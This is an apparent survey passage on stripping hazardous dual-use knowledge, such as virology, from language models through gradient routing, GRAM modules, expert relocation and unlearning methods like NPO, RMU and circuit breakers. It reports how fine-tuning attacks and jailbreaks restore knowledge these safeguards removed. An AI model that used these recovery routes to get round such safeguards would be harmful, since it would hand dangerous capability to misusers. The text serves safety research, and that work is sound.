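Here $L$ is the loss, $v$ is a value inside the network, and each $u$ is a value computed directly from $v$. The mask $\alpha$ can differ from passage to passage. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the gradient, so the passage doesn't update weights that affect the loss only through that connection. The mask doesn't change the network's prediction, because it applies only to the backward pass.

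Cloud and colleagues trained a 20-layer, 303-million-parameter model on web text. In 13 of the layers, they let the gradient pass through only one number in the token's vector whenever the next token was "California". After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, although the restriction had never applied to them. Adding a constant to that number made the model write about California.

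They then used the method to remove a subject from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the data. They added neurons to some layers and, on selected tokens in the forest stories, reduced the learning rate of the original neurons, sometimes below zero. After training, they deleted the added neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

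Anyone who can label dangerous text well enough to route it could also filter it out, so routing needs some further advantage. Cloud and colleagues found that routing removed the subject of forests better than filtering did when only some of the forest stories were labelled and filtering left the rest in the training data. They call the effect absorption, meaning that routing a narrow set of examples also draws related knowledge into the chosen weights, as happened with Oregon and Sacramento.

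### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed where the mask applies. They calculate all the gradients as usual and then set some of them to zero just before the update, a method they call selective gradient masking. Blocking a gradient partway through the network also alters the updates of every weight before that point, and it can still let the forget set change the matrix that produces an MLP's output.

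They reserve one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer for the forget set. What happens to a passage depends on its label:

| Label | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | All | Reserved weights only |
| Confidently harmless | General weights only | General weights only |
| None, or uncertain | All | All |

The second row prepares the model for life without the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero after training.

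To test the method with wrong labels, the team trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set, and hid the labels of a growing share of the Spanish stories. Filtering became much less effective as soon as a few unlabelled Spanish stories stayed in the training data, while masking declined slowly. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, masking removed the language almost as well as a perfect filter did. Masking also made the model's English somewhat worse, roughly as much as stopping the filtered model's training at 80% would.

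Shilov and colleagues also measured how much Spanish reached the general weights. They call this leakage:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the training data}}$$

When 20% of the Spanish was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which gives a leakage of about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns from every token the filter misses in the ordinary way. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This trend is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

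When the team varied both kinds of labelling error, filtering matched masking at removing Spanish only if the labels caught every Spanish story. A real filter for virology would probably miss some documents.

A second experiment used real labels. The team trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set. Wikipedia's classifier assigned each article only one category, so an article on medicine could contain a lot of unlabelled biology. The team compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

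After deletion, the masked model was as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the computing power. The equivalent figure for the filtered models was 4% to 5%. In the related subjects, masking reduced performance by as much as losing 38% of the training compute would, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. On general knowledge, the loss from masking was equivalent to 5% of the compute, whereas the filtered models improved because general text had replaced the removed articles. Masking therefore removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and did less damage to medicine and chemistry, but the weak filter damaged those subjects far less than masking did.

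The team then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it matched the ordinary model on biology. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed 50 steps, while the masked model needed 350. The strictly filtered model also needed 350 steps and the weakly filtered one 325, so masking did about as well as never training on the labelled text. In a comparison that allowed for the masked model's weaker general knowledge, it relearned biology faster than the weakly filtered model at first and then converged with it. Shilov and colleagues think this means masking removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

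The larger problem is that the model was weak at biology even before deletion. A vetted biologist would want the reserved weights left in, but with them the model only matched an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. The reserved weights were too few, or too isolated, to learn the subject properly. When the team enlarged the reserved set and let biology text update some shared weights as well, the model matched an ordinary one trained with 70% of the compute. Deletion lowered that figure to 12%, a weaker removal than filtering achieved. The method can therefore produce two useful models from one training run, but better biology performance before deletion comes with weaker removal.

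### How GRAM works

Roland and colleagues at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, designed their method around this need for several versions. GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, adds a small extra MLP to every layer for each dual-use subject. A layer computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

The vector $h_{\text{in}}$ enters the layer's MLP stage and $h_{\text{out}}$ leaves it. $E_1$ is the core MLP, which is always on ($m_1 = 1$), and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, one per dual-use subject. $m_i$ is 1 if $E_i$ is on and 0 if it is off. If the modules are virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, in that order, a version for a virology laboratory uses $m = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0)$, and the public version uses $m = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$.

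During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model make the prediction and which parts training updates. On a virology batch, the virology module and the core, which here includes the attention heads and all other shared weights, make the prediction together. Training always updates the module but updates the core only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$, the auxiliary spread. On a batch of general text, the core makes the prediction and training updates it. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, the core robustness, training also switches on one random module and updates it too. A third setting, $p_{\text{af}}$, determines how often training draws text from each dual-use subject.

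Auxiliary spread controls the same trade-off that Shilov and colleagues encountered. In a test on children's stories, when the core never learned from the special topics ($p_{\text{as}} = 0$), the model's compute ratio was 0.88 on topics whose modules were on and 0.69 on topics whose modules were off. A compute ratio of 1 matches an ordinary model trained on everything. When the core always learned from the special topics ($p_{\text{as}} = 1$), the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89, so the model improved both on topics it was meant to know and on topics it was meant to lack. Roland and colleagues chose values of 0.3 and 0.5. Anthropic's summary describes the general weights as frozen during dual-use batches, but at these settings they were frozen only 70% or 50% of the time.

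Core robustness addresses the disruption that switching on a module can cause to the model's ordinary work if modules never train on general text. Without such training ($p_{\text{cr}} = 0$), the compute ratio on general stories was 0.98 with every module off, but 0.87 with one on. At $p_{\text{cr}}$ values between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. At $p_{\text{cr}} = 1$, the core had come to depend on the modules, and its ratio without them fell to 0.79.

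A developer can remove a capability without retraining by setting its module's $m_i$ to 0 or deleting the module's weights. Setting $m_i$ between 0 and 1 turns the module partly on. Roland and colleagues found that the capability rose smoothly as $m_i$ increased, while general performance stayed flat.

### The test on children's stories

The first full test used 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave modules to the first four topics in alphabetical order: alien encounters, bygone eras, cultural traditions and deadlines. Stories on the other 44 topics served as the general text. They trained a 26-million-parameter GRAM model and compared it with five models trained on filtered data, one on the general text alone and four on the general text plus one of the four topics.

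In one example, the prompt describes a boy woken by a strange whirring sound outside his home. With the alien module on, the boy meets a small glowing alien in the yard. With it off, the story is still coherent but has no aliens, and the boy finds tiny robots working in the fields.

The researchers also tested several alternatives. The most important is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, on a filtered base model. The developer first trains a base model on general text alone, then freezes it and trains a small add-on for each dual-use subject. The add-on changes a weight matrix $W$ to

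$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are long, thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. For the 800-million-parameter models in a later test, $W$ had 1,600 × 6,400 entries, about 10.2 million. Its adapter had about 1 million, the same budget as a GRAM module. Removing the adapter returns the base model, which never trained on text labelled as dual-use.

Full fine-tuning works the same way but changes every weight, so each profile needs its own copy of the model. DEMix, an earlier design, gives each topic its own MLP without a shared core. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to give every token equal probability on the forget set.

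| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning of copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The figures are compute ratios, averaged over the five profiles. GRAM nearly matches filtering in every column, with one training run instead of five. A score of 0.77 on removed topics is therefore about what a model gets without ever training on them. The adapters have the lowest scores on removed topics of any method that worked at all, but they are weaker on general stories because part of a fixed training budget went to the adapters. Fine-tuning for 75 steps almost completely reversed MaxEnt's removal,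 which suggests that MaxEnt had only suppressed the topics.

Four topics is a small number, so Roland and colleagues also tried up to 20, keeping the total amount of special text fixed. Performance on general stories and on kept topics barely changed. The score on removed topics rose from about 0.65 to 0.74, probably because each module had less text to learn its topic from.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

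The second test used real scientific text and code. Roland and colleagues trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of the four dual-use subjects. Each subject made up only 0.25% of the data, a more realistic share than the biology in Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment. The core data included general papers so that a model with the virology module off wouldn't do badly simply because it wasn't used to the format of a scientific paper.

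Each module had 49 million parameters. The researchers sampled the dual-use text at three or four times its natural share and used less general text to keep the total compute equal.

Averaged over five profiles, GRAM and the adapters roughly matched filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects. Fine-tuning on 1.3% of the original text on a removed subject recovered no more from GRAM than from the filtered models, but the same fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. In sentences the researchers chose as illustrations, removing the virology module raised the loss mainly on words such as "latency" and "viral" and hardly at all on grammar. Because these sentences were handpicked, they are weaker evidence than the averages.

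GRAM and the adapters differ in both structure and training. In a smaller experiment with 100-million-parameter models, the team built GRAM's modules as adapters and the filtered base's add-ons as small MLPs. Neither change made much difference to the results, which depended instead on when and how the models learned the dual-use text.

### Sixteen profiles from four modules

Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one GRAM model has $2^4 = 16$ capability profiles. In general, $N-1$ modules give $2^{N-1}$ profiles. Ten modules would give 1,024 profiles, and a developer who used filtering instead would need a separate training run for each.

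This works only if the modules can operate together, which the training doesn't guarantee. In the standard setup, GRAM never trains with more than one module on. Even so, the 800-million-parameter model was as good at virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone. Adding all four adapters to the filtered base, by contrast, made it worse at every subject. Roland and colleagues can't yet explain why GRAM's modules combine better than the adapters. They report results for the five profiles with at most one module on and the profile with all four, which leaves ten of the sixteen untested.

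GRAM's clearest practical advantage over adapters is probably that it can combine subjects. A hospital might need virology and specialised code but not nuclear physics. Adapters are simpler and did about as well on a single subject, so they may be enough if most customers need only one. They may do less well with more dual-use text, since a low-rank adapter has limited capacity.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

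Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, scaling the amount of training text in proportion to model size. In each, they kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM and the adapters performed similarly to filtering at every size. On the removed subjects, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size.

Their explanation is that a small model improves at nuclear physics mostly by getting better at English, which general text also teaches. A larger model also learns actual nuclear physics, which a model trained without nuclear physics text can't do. But these comparisons are all relative. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that, in absolute terms, bigger models are still better at the subjects they are supposed to lack. The absolute level matters more when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

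Larger models were also harder to restore by fine-tuning, but the attack used about half a million tokens per subject at every model size. That was roughly a fifth of what the smallest ordinary model had trained on for each subject, and about 0.2% of what the largest had. An attacker might well use more data against a larger model.

The two largest sizes had only one run each, and GRAM's unusually good result at 5 billion parameters on virology, the subject it kept, is misleading. To save memory, training adds up gradients from several small batches before changing the weights, and in the smaller runs gradients from general text had diluted the modules' updates. The team fixed this for the largest run but left an earlier workaround in place, so the module got more virology text than it needed. In a separate test at 200 million parameters, the fix alone, which has nothing to do with GRAM's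 main idea, raised the compute ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11.

### Half the labels missing, and absorption

All of these tests depended on every passage having the right label. To relax that requirement, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data and trained 400-million-parameter models on it. Filtering and the adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general text. GRAM switched on and updated the core and every module for each unlabelled batch. The researchers also made the modules much smaller, which they found necessary for good performance.

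With all the modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the dual-use subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapters. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and the other two scored 0.99. Half the dual-use text was therefore enough for the filtered model to learn most of what an ordinary model learned, while GRAM put much more of that knowledge in modules the developer could delete. Filtering is the standard for other methods when labels are perfect, so the fact that GRAM removed more dual-use knowledge than filtering here is the strongest argument for routing.

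Absorption is the proposed reason. Once labelled text has trained the virology module, unlabelled virology should mostly change that module too. The arithmetic of an MLP suggests how this could happen. Since a neuron contributes $a_i v_i$ to the output, its activation times its value, the gradient for the value is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = a_i\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{\text{out}}}$$

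Suppose a neuron in the virology module has an activation of 3 on a virology passage and a neuron in the core has an activation of 0.1. Under plain gradient descent, the same prediction error changes the first neuron's output weights 30 times as much. Labelled virology text has already trained the module's neurons to respond to such passages, so they should learn most from new ones. The core also has less to learn if the module already predicts the text well. However, the core has many more neurons, and small changes to all of them could add up.

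Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly in their Spanish model. With all masks off, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the reserved weights than English text did, which they take as confirmation of absorption. However, Spanish and English changed the general weights by similar amounts, which fits the theory less well. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes may matter as well as the size. Roland and colleagues are more cautious about their own result, calling absorption a hypothesis and saying that nobody has yet tested directly whether it explains GRAM's advantage.

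Another reason for caution about the half-labelled test is that a real classifier misses particular kinds of text, perhaps old veterinary handbooks or forum posts full of slang, rather than losing labels at random. If it misses nearly all text of one kind, the virology module will have few or no labelled examples of that kind to start from. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

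### Isolating single sources

GRAM needs a module for each subject, which is practical for four or twenty subjects but not for millions. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) wanted to be able to remove a single document, for example after a copyright claim. The models in their paper, *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (NULLs), have a shared backbone of neurons that are always on and a large pool of "sink" neurons. Each source of text switches on its own small selection from the pool. A random number generator seeded with the source's name makes the selection, so nobody has to store a list for each source.

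They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. About 75,000 articles use each sink, but two articles share only one or two sinks on average. An article's knowledge therefore lies in a combination of sinks that no other article is likely to use.

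The model stores a fact from one article in that article's sinks, even though no gradient mask determines what is stored there. According to Ghosal and colleagues, this happens because the sinks face less interference from other text than the backbone does. The sinks learn the fact first and leave little for the backbone to learn, which resembles absorption.

When the researchers replaced an article's sinks with those of the most similar article, the model lost most facts that appeared only in the first article. It kept facts that other articles repeated, and it behaved much like a model retrained without the article. Conventional unlearning damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. On four general benchmarks, the model averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

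That selectivity suits copyright but not most misuse, because dangerous knowledge is rarely confined to one source. Removing one virology paper would leave everything that other papers also report. A developer could instead treat a whole subject as one source, and Ghosal and colleagues tried something similar with the seven Harry Potter books. With that sink turned off, the model relearned the books no faster than a model that had never trained on them. By contrast, fine-tuning reversed a conventional unlearning method within 10 steps.

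Before an open-weight release, the developer would have to set a sink's neurons to zero permanently, because otherwise anyone who knew the source's name could regenerate the selection of neurons and switch the sink back on. Ghosal and colleagues describe this option, but their experiments only switch sinks on and off. They also note that a developer has to define the sources before training, so how to handle a removal request that doesn't match one of them remains an unsolved problem.

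### Moving knowledge in a model that already exists

All of these methods require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from an already trained model. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Two of the three models they used have 256 experts per layer and use eight for each token.

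REX first finds the experts that hazardous text uses much more often than general text does. It copies eight of them in each layer to make new, removable experts, and weakens the originals. Then it continues training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the new experts, while general text can neither use nor change them. The original experts train only on general text, so their hazardous knowledge gradually fades. Two extra penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them. The new experts' share of the routing for biology text rose from 17–27% before this training to 65–76% after it.

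With the new experts deleted, the three models still scored between 63% and 70% on the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, where guessing scores 25%. As a control, Jin and colleagues deleted the same number of randomly chosen original experts from one model, and its score hardly changed. The new experts therefore did hold hazardous knowledge, but so did attention layers and other parts that the relocation did not touch. The researchers had to apply RMU lightly to remove the rest.

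The table shows the percentage of WMDP biology questions each model answered correctly. Fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science parts removed.

| Model | Original | REX | REX, fine-tuned before deletion | REX, fine-tuned after deletion | RMU alone | RMU alone, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
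| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 | 29.2 | 60.8 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the results for fine-tuning before deletion. The developer reattaches the removable experts, trains the whole model to follow instructions, and then deletes the experts along with whatever hazardous knowledge they picked up. This is a good way for a developer to prepare a model, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts and can only fine-tune what remains. The column for fine-tuning after deletion is closer to that situation, and its scores rise to between 56% and 65%. On Gemma 4, REX is then only 5 points better than RMU alone. The fine-tuning in this test used instruction data without biology. An attacker would train on biology and would probably recover more of the hazardous knowledge.

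REX also lowered scores in nearby subjects. On Intern-S2, the version with RMU alone scored 85.8% on exam questions in biology and health, while the REX version scored 68.2%. In all other subjects the gap was 1 point. REX seems to have removed much ordinary medical knowledge along with the hazardous knowledge, which may partly explain why its removal lasts longer. But the version with the experts left in keeps most of the original ability. On Qwen3.5, it scored 81.7% on the biology questions after fine-tuning, compared with 84.0% for the original model after the same fine-tuning.

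### Limits

The evidence for GRAM and selective gradient masking consists mostly of measurements of next-token loss. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, and no one has tested whether a person could get useful help with virology from a GRAM model with the relevant module turned off. REX has benchmark scores, but they come from a multiple-choice test closely related to its training text.

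No one has published a run at the scale of the leading models either. The largest GRAM model has 5 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any production model and isn't sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues expect that a production version would take significant engineering work, which developers might prefer to avoid.

Later training could also undo the separation. A chatbot needs instruction training after pretraining, and some of that data will touch on dual-use subjects. The core could relearn virology if this training changes it, but if only the modules change, the public version may never learn to handle such questions sensibly. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this stage would strengthen or weaken the separation. In REX, fine-tuning with the removable experts attached kept much of the new hazardous knowledge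 inside them, which is somewhat encouraging.

A developer who serves vetted users with GRAM also keeps the virology module on its servers. Anyone who steals the full set of weights gets that module, even if it is switched off for the public. A filtered model has no virology knowledge to steal.

The hardest limit to overcome is that dual-use knowledge is entangled with general knowledge. Routing assigns each passage to a subject, but a paper on how a virus enters cells covers both virology and cell biology. If the core learns from it, some virology remains after the module is removed. If the core doesn't, the public model misses some cell biology that a medical student might need. Anthropic accepts that some dual-use capabilities may be impossible to separate cleanly from general knowledge by any method.

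## Editing knowledge out of a trained model

Filtering and most forms of routing help only developers who plan for them before training. But testers often discover the danger only when they examine the finished model, and developers who build on someone else's open-weight model never chose its training data. Retraining a large model from scratch can cost hundreds of millions of dollars (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026, *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*).

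Unlearning takes far less compute. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026), each unlearning run for a model with 7 to 8 billion parameters took about an hour on at most four GPUs.

Nearly all the methods fine-tune the model on a loss with two terms. The forget term worsens performance on the forget set, and the retain term preserves performance on the retain set. The methods differ mainly in the forget term and partly in their purpose. Some researchers want a model that behaves as if it had never seen particular documents, while others, including those concerned with dual-use knowledge, want it to fail at a whole subject. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) argues that "unlearning" covers two distinct problems and that researchers should state which one they are addressing. The main methods date from 2024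 or earlier, but they are still the standard baselines.

### Raising the loss on the forget set

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, raising the loss instead of lowering it. If $y$ is the text to forget and $x$ is the text before it, gradient ascent minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_F}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

over the forget set $\mathcal{D}_F$. This falls as $y$ becomes less likely, and it can fall forever. Cutting a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises its penalty from 4.6 to 9.2, and cutting it to one in a million raises it to 13.8. The algorithm therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

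Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) named the result catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. They tried to make a 7-billion-parameter model forget some of the 200 fictitious authors in TOFU, a benchmark of made-up biographies, and judged success by how closely the edited model resembled one never trained on those biographies. When they used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the authors, the resemblance peaked after six steps and then fell drastically. In a similar run with 5% of the authors, the model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, that gradient ascent moves the weights somewhere new instead of retracing the path of the original training, and leaves much of the model's internal representation of the subject intact.

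Zhang and colleagues' remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a way of training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected ones, which are the forget set. With $P_0$ for the original model's probabilities, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

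where $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by a weight for each example:

$$w = \frac{2\,P_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta}}{P_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta} + P_0(y \mid x)^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two models are identical and $w = 1$, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. If $\beta = 1$, then by the time an answer is a hundred times less likely than before, $w$ is about 0.02 and training barely lowers the answer's probability any further. On TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method tested that could make the model forget 10% of the authors while largely preserving its usefulness. Fictitious authors are easy to forget, though, because none of the model's other knowledge depends on them.

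### Scrambling the model's internal activity

NPO acts on the model's outputs, while representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the vectors inside it, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) puts the contrast. RMU comes from the same 2024 paper as the WMDP benchmark, *The WMDP Benchmark* by Li, Pan and colleagues. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_F} \sum_{t \in x} \big\| M_\theta(t) - c\,u \big\|^2}_{\text{forget}} \;+\; \alpha\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_R} \sum_{t \in x} \big\| M_\theta(t) - M_0(t) \big\|^2}_{\text{retain}}$$

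Here $M_\theta(t)$ is the vector for token $t$ at one chosen layer of the model being edited, and $M_0(t)$ is the vector for the same token in a frozen copy of the original. The direction $u$ is a fixed, random unit vector. The number $c$ sets the length of the target vector, $\mathcal{D}_R$ is the retain set, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain term.

The forget term is smallest when every token of hazardous text produces the same vector, $c\,u$, which carries no information about the passage to the later layers. According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation* (2024), this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. The retain term keeps the vectors for ordinary text where they were. Li and colleagues found that updating only the chosen layer and the two before it was enough, which made it practical to edit a model with 34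 billion parameters.

The retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Harmless biology and cybersecurity text had also been collected for this purpose, but the method worked better without it, because training on text so similar to the forget set risked teaching the model what it was supposed to forget. Leaving it out meant that related harmless knowledge was poorly protected. A passage on vaccine design, for example, may resemble the forget set much more than it resembles a typical Wikipedia article. The changed weights then push its vectors towards $c\,u$ as well, and the retain term does little to prevent this.

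### Imitating a novice

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, wanted an edited model to write fluently even about the subject it had lost. Their method, erasure of language memory (ELM), uses the model's own idea of how an expert and a novice write. They put a phrase such as "written by a specialist in bioweapons" ($c_-$) or "written by a novice" ($c_+$) in front of a passage, and compare the probabilities the model gives each next token. The edited model then learns to match

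$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t) \propto P_0(x_t)\left(\frac{P_0(x_t \mid c_+)}{P_0(x_t \mid c_-)}\right)^{\eta}$$

where every probability also depends on the earlier text, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose only two words could come next, a technical term and a vague one, and the model gives the technical term a probability of 0.6. After the expert phrase this is 0.8, and after the novice phrase it is 0.2. With $\eta = 1$, the technical term gets $0.6 \times 0.2/0.8 = 0.15$ and the vague word gets $0.4 \times 0.8/0.2 = 1.6$. Rescaled to add up to 1, the technical term's probability has dropped from 0.6 to about 0.09.

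ELM edits a model by training low-rank adapters in its early layers. One loss term erases the target knowledge, and a retain term keeps the model's predictions unchanged on other text. Unlike MaxEnt, ELM trains the model towards readable text, though small models need a third term for fluency. On Llama 3 70B, the largest model Gandikota and colleagues edited, accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 82% to 32%.

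### Circuit breaking

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed circuit breaking to stop a model partway through a harmful answer, whatever prompt had led to it. It builds on RMU but has no fixed target. Training only has to make the vectors for harmful text perpendicular to what they used to be:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\, \text{ReLU}\big(\cos(M_0(x_s),\, M_\theta(x_s))\big) + c_r\, \big\| M_0(x_r) - M_\theta(x_r) \big\|$$

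The first term applies to harmful text $x_s$ and the second to harmless text $x_r$. The ReLU function replaces negative cosines with zero, so training stops pushing the vectors apart once they are perpendicular. Only the first term counts at the start ($c_r = 0$), and the two terms have equal weight by the end.

The edited vectors no longer carry harmful content in the directions where the later layers read it, so the answer breaks down. To build the harmful set, Zou and colleagues kept harmful answers but deleted the requests behind them. With the requests included, a model with refusal training would have processed the text as something to refuse, and the edit would have disrupted the refusal. On Llama 3 8B, the average success rate across ten tests using harmful requests, nine of which were attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while a score for conversation quality hardly changed. These tests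 count harmful answers, so they give little evidence about which facts are still in the weights.

### Damage to boundary knowledge

In 2024, Li and colleagues found that unlearning could damage a model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. They used an early version of their method to edit Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The edited model kept its scores on college biology and computer science but scored much lower on introductory virology and computer security. But reporting scores on neighbouring subjects separately never became standard, and many studies give only an overall MMLU score.

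WMDP++, which Diamant and colleagues released in August 2026, tests boundary knowledge directly. They had GPT-5.2 sort WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions into 25 categories each, then write four harmless questions per category at a similar technical level, for a total of 100 boundary questions per subject. They also attacked the edited models with three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around safeguards) and recorded the highest score.

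The tests covered RMU, ELM, NPO and two newer methods, SimNPO and OrthoGrad, on Llama 3 8B and Zephyr-7B. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison. OrthoGrad removes the part of each forget update that would affect a small retain set. The table shows the biology results as percentages of correct answers, where guessing scores 25. It lists the methods for each model from lowest to highest hazardous score.

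| Model and method | Hazardous biology | Hazardous biology, best jailbreak | MMLU | School and college biology | Boundary biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 69 | – | 60 | 75 | 100 |
| RMU | 25 | 28 | 40 | 38 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 26 | 60 | 37 | 42 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27 | 62 | 54 | 62 | 38 |
| NPO | 29 | 54 | 49 | 54 | 36 |
| ELM | 33 | 49 | 54 | 66 | 48 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 66 | – | 59 | 72 | 98 |
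| NPO | 25 | 52 | 42 | 37 | 26 |
| ELM | 27 | 54 | 53 | 46 | 28 |
| OrthoGrad | 31 | 47 | 53 | 58 | 36 |
| RMU | 32 | 36 | 58 | 69 | 47 |
| SimNPO | 46 | 41 | 47 | 60 | 67 |

RMU damaged Zephyr-7B's performance on harmless boundary questions nearly as much as on hazardous ones, which the usual measures don't show. Accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 0.66 to 0.32, close to guessing, and MMLU fell only from 0.59 to 0.58, but accuracy on the boundary questions fell from 0.98 to 0.47. Measured by how far each score is above guessing, the edited model kept 97% of its general knowledge, 16% of its hazardous biology and 30% of its boundary biology.

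The MMLU average hides this because it covers 57 subjects, from law to astronomy. If the subjects counted equally, a model that lost one completely, dropping from 59% to the 25% expected from guessing, would lose only 0.6 points from its average. RMU's drop of 1.1 points could therefore conceal the loss of nearly two whole subjects. Even the school and college biology scores fell by only 3 points, since most biology at that level is not closely related to dangerous virology.

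With one small exception, methods that lowered the hazardous score more also lowered the boundary score more. Nine of the ten edited models scored 33% or less on hazardous biology, and none of those nine answered half the boundary questions correctly. The cybersecurity results follow much the same pattern, apart from OrthoGrad on Llama. This suggests that the methods differ more in how much of both kinds of knowledge they remove than in how precisely they separate the two. The settings also matter, since RMU did far more general damage to Llama than to Zephyr.

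Some of the lost boundary knowledge was only suppressed. When Diamant and colleagues put solved boundary questions in front of each new one, the ELM version of Zephyr rose from 28% to 93%, but the RMU version fell from 47% to 25%. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) offers a likely explanation for the drop. It found that a single word from the forget set, even without hostile intent, can make RMU-type models misbehave on an ordinary question, and solved virology questions contain many such words. A vaccine researcher who pastes notes into the prompt could therefore make the model's answers worse.

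A hundred questions are enough to establish damage this large. For RMU on Zephyr, the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 57%, far below the original 98%. They are too few to rank methods that are several points apart. Three other limits matter more:

- A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones.
- The original Llama answered every boundary biology question correctly, though it got only 69% on WMDP. Either the boundary questions are much easier, despite a prompt asking for PhD-level ones, or their wording gives answers away. They can't show how an edited model handles the problems that occupy a working virologist.
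- Where the team tuned a method itself, it chose settings by their effect on the hazardous questions and MMLU. Settings chosen with boundary knowledge in mind might have done less harm.

### Trying to protect nearby knowledge

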